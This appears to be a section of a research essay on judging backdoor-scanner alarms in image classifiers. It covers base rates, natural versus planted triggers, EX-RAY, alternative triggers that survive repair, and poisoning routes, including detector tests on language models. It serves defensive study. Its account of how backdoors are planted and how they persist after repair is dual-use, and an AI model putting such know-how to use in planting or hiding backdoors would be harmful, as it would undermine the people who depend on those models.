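The effect should depend on the scanner's decision rule. A scanner with a fixed size limit, such as ABS, will flag fewer clean models if all their triggers grow. Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes across the classes of one model, so doubling every trigger leaves its anomaly index unchanged. Uneven growth can raise the index. In the earlier ten-class example, the smallest trigger had a size of 50 and an index of 2.25. If hardening doubled all the other sizes but left that one alone, its index would rise to 6.0. Triggers between similar classes are the most likely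 to stay small, because those classes have the least room to move apart. It is also unclear whether adversarial training helps, since the clean models that most teams misjudged in TrojAI's Round 4 had stronger adversarial training than the rest.

A user with 5% of the original training data can harden a suspicious model, but this removes a planted trigger along with many natural ones. Hardening may make the model safer to use, but it also removes the evidence of tampering. Tao and colleagues instead propose that makers harden their models before release and publish the resulting trigger sizes. If somebody later planted a small trigger, the trigger size for the affected pair of classes would fall well below the published value. If the maker never hardened the model, the user would still have to tell a natural trigger from a planted one.

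## What should be concluded from a small recovered trigger?

When a scanner flags a model, the probability that somebody planted a backdoor depends on both how common backdoored models are and how often the scanner is wrong.

### The same alarm in a competition and on a download site

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all models have an injected backdoor, and a scanner flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is then

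$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, 1,000 models would give these results on average:

| Backdoored models among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

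The top row resembles a competition like TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the same alarm is wrong eleven times out of twelve. The alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 8%, but 8% is a poor basis for claiming that a model has one.

If one model in a hundred is backdoored, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below 0.9%. To demonstrate a rate that low with an exact 95% interval, a developer would need to test about 400 clean models without a false alarm. Many of the tests described earlier used between 10 and 50.

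There seems to be no reliable figure for how many image classifiers in public collections have backdoors. The closest evidence is from *CLIBE* (2024), which scanned 49 text models with more than 100 monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and flagged three. Two of these made hardly any errors when tested with several kinds of trigger. The researchers reported possible backdoor behaviour, apparently in the third, to Hugging Face. Even if that model had a backdoor and the other 48 didn't, one case in 49 is compatible with a true share from 0.05% to 11%.

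Counts of "malicious models" measure malicious code in the files that come with a model, not backdoors in the trained weights. The Next Web (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models, contained hundreds that could run arbitrary code on the computers of people who downloaded them. *Models Are Codes* (2024) also studies this kind of code. Either problem can occur without the other, so a file that steals passwords may contain a clean classifier.

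The user therefore has to choose a starting probability that the model has a backdoor, based on what they know about the model. This probability should be lower for a classifier from PyTorch's official site than for one from an anonymous account, so two users can get the same scan result and reasonably draw different conclusions.

### Exploitable, unusual or planted

A recovered trigger can support three different claims: that an attacker could exploit the model with this pattern, that the model is unusual among comparable clean ones, and that somebody planted the pattern.

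Exploitability is the easiest to establish, and it doesn't depend on the model's history. The user pastes the pattern onto new pictures and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. If the worry is a sticker on a real object, the user also needs to print the pattern and photograph it from different angles and distances.

To show that the model is unusual, the user has to run the same search on clean models for comparison. The result depends on which clean models he chooses. TrojAI's clean model #123, with its two blue octagons, might look very unusual next to classifiers for other signs, but probably not next to classifiers trained on the same octagons.

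The best evidence that someone planted a trigger comes from records of the model's history, such as training images that carry both the pattern and the wrong label, or a log of somebody changing the weights. Measurements on the finished model can make planting more or less probable, but only under some assumption about how planted triggers differ from natural ones.

One of these claims can be true of a model without the others being true. The clean VGG16 that assigned almost all of ImageNet's validation pictures to one class was clearly exploitable. But Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every model they searched, so exploitability alone hardly makes a model unusual.

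### Following up one alarm

Suppose a user has downloaded a classifier for German road signs from an unknown account. The scanner from the table above flags it because a small patch makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs. If one such model in a hundred has a backdoor, the flag raises the probability that this one does to 8%.

The next step is to test the patch on stop signs that the search didn't use. If it works on 90 out of 100, the true ASR is probably between 82% and 95%. The model is then exploitable, at least digitally, and a car shouldn't rely on it alone. But the ASR is weak evidence of where the patch came from, because natural patches in clean public classifiers can work just as well. Planted triggers can also be less effective than this. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues planted slight warps with ASRs from 54% to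 87%.

A low ASR doesn't show that the model is clean either, because the search may have worked poorly or the attacker may have accepted a less reliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on a small set of language models whose planted triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four of the detectors had perfectly separated clean from backdoored models when the triggers were more reliable. On the weaker backdoors, their results varied widely and at worst were roughly at chance.

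The user can also look at the patch. If it shows part of a red ring and some digits, it is a piece of a speed-limit sign, which suggests a natural trigger. But an attacker can use natural features too. Liu and colleagues describe a composite attack on a face recogniser in which the trigger is the presence of two particular people in one picture, so nothing in it looks artificial. A patch that looks like random pixels doesn't prove there was an attack either, since searches on a clean ResNet-50 also returned such patterns.

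EX-RAY does this check more systematically, by comparing the neurons behind the trigger with those that normally separate the two classes. On TrojAI's Round 2, after ABS had searched for patches, EX-RAY kept 198 of 254 correct alarms (78%) and 19 of 218 false ones (9%), so the verdict "injected" was about nine times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one. As a rough guide, that verdict would raise the user's 8% to about 45%, while the verdict "natural" would lower it to about 2%.

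These figures come from artificial signs and a different scanner, so they may not hold for the user's model. They also shouldn't be treated as independent of the user's own impression of the patch, because both mainly reflect whether the trigger resembles the target class.

Next, the user can paste the patch onto stop signs and test it on road-sign classifiers that other people trained. If the patch works there too, tampering with the downloaded model alone can't explain its effect. Planted triggers usually don't work on other models. When Abad and colleagues applied theirs to clean models, the attack success rate was close to chance, at about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. This shows only that those models don't respond to these particular triggers. It doesn't confirm the paper's claim that the clean models have no inherent backdoor region.

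A trigger's transfer to other classifiers is misleading if they share the contamination, for example because they all trained on the same poisoned public data or started from the same backdoored model. A failed transfer doesn't prove that someone planted the trigger, since natural triggers don't always transfer.

Comparing the patch's size with the sizes of patches recovered from clean reference models is better than relying on the scanner's own cut-off, provided the reference models had similar training. A small p-value from this comparison supports the claim that the model is unusual. It isn't independent of the scanner's alarm, because both are based on the patch's size. It also can't rule out a benign cause, such as an odd feature in the model's training images.

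The provenance of the data and weights bears most directly on whether someone planted the trigger. If the maker published a checksum (a short code computed from the file), the user can verify that nobody has changed the file since. But an attacker may have acted before then. Reese and colleagues list poisoned web-scale data, tampering on rented training platforms, and insiders among the possible routes.

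If the training pictures are available, the user can search them for the patch. Several hundred stop signs that carry the patch and are labeled "speed limit" would be strong evidence of tampering, though not of who did it. Finding nothing is less informative, because the published pictures may not be the ones the maker used, and the attacker's trigger may look different from the recovered patch. An attacker can also alter the weights directly, as Tao and colleagues note.

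### A backdoor can have more than one key

Abad and colleagues argue that many patterns can activate a planted backdoor, not only the one the attacker used in training. They call these alternative triggers. To find them, they compare the network's internal features for pictures with and without the planted trigger. If $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of the two groups, the direction in which the trigger moves a picture is

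$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

They then change a picture $x$ slightly, in many small steps, so as to increase

$$-\ell\big(t,f(x)\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's target class $t$. The second rewards moving the picture's internal features, $\varphi(x)$, in the same direction as the planted trigger does. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term.

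Changes of up to 32 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale moved 63% to 100% of the pictures into the target class, depending on the dataset, the network and the planted attack. Many alternative triggers also worked after repair. On a CIFAR-10 network repaired with NAD, the original triggers succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time, about chance, while the alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

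Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every picture, so the changes are ordinary adversarial examples, which also work on clean networks. They didn't run the attack on clean models as a control, so we can't tell how much of its success depends on the backdoor. Their backdoor region doesn't help isolate the effect, because at one point they define it as all features that the last layer assigns to the target class. That includes the features of genuine pictures of the class and of any successful targeted attack on any model.

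The evidence is better for patterns that work on many images. Sun and colleagues' substitute patches were more effective than the planted triggers, and one patch recovered in TrojAI's Round 11 had the same effect as a planted colour filter. The pattern recovered from a backdoored model therefore may not be the planted one, although in Round 11 it usually looked similar.

The user with the road-sign classifier could therefore miss the attacker's real trigger if he searches the training pictures for the recovered patch. A natural-looking patch doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because it may be a natural trigger in a model that also has a planted one. If he retrains the model to ignore the patch, another pattern may still activate the backdoor.

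Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people assumed, because a defender only has to find some pattern that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger. That may be true of the search, but the result is harder to interpret because the defender can't recognise a planted trigger by its appearance, and clean models also have patterns that have the same effect.

### Blame and danger

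Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a trigger that nobody planted. Liu and colleagues don't blame model makers for natural backdoors and think careful users can keep such models. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which would be little use if they constantly raised false alarms. They also want makers to publish how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.

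Tao and colleagues call inherent backdoors "equally dangerous as injected backdoors", because an attacker who can find a working trigger in a clean model does not need to poison anything.

Reese and colleagues take a position in between. They call planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack" because the natural patches they found in Round 11 were less reliable. But they add that natural vulnerabilities can still reach worrying success rates and may pose a risk where even smaller losses of accuracy matter. They are less consistent about whether detectors can tell the two apart. They say that TrojAI overcame the problem of clean models that mimic backdoored ones, but also list reliable ways to distinguish them as future research.

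Nobody argues that a natural trigger is evidence of sabotage, and Tao and colleagues don't accuse the makers of clean models of anything. But a maker may still have been negligent. If a natural trigger comes from a flaw in the dataset, as Liu and colleagues suspect for dissimilar classes, the maker could have corrected that flaw. And if hardening before release became standard practice, as Tao and colleagues propose, a maker who skipped it could deserve some blame for a trigger that nobody planted.

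The two groups disagree about risk, but on fewer points than the slogans suggest. Part of the disagreement is about measurements, and both groups could be right about their own because they tested different patches on different models.

An attacker who planted a trigger already knows it and doesn't need to see the model again. An attacker who wants to use a natural trigger has to find it first, using the model itself or a similar one. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection against natural triggers but none against a planted one. This difference mostly disappears for a model that anyone can download, because every attacker can run the same search as the user.

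How much risk is acceptable depends on how the classifier is used. A patch that makes it label hummingbirds as juncos is tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs. A patch that works on 90% of stop signs makes the road-sign classifier unfit for use in a car, whether the weakness was planted or arose naturally. But even after EX-RAY labels the patch "injected", the probability that somebody planted it is only about 45%, so the user has reason to reject the model but not enough evidence to accuse its maker.
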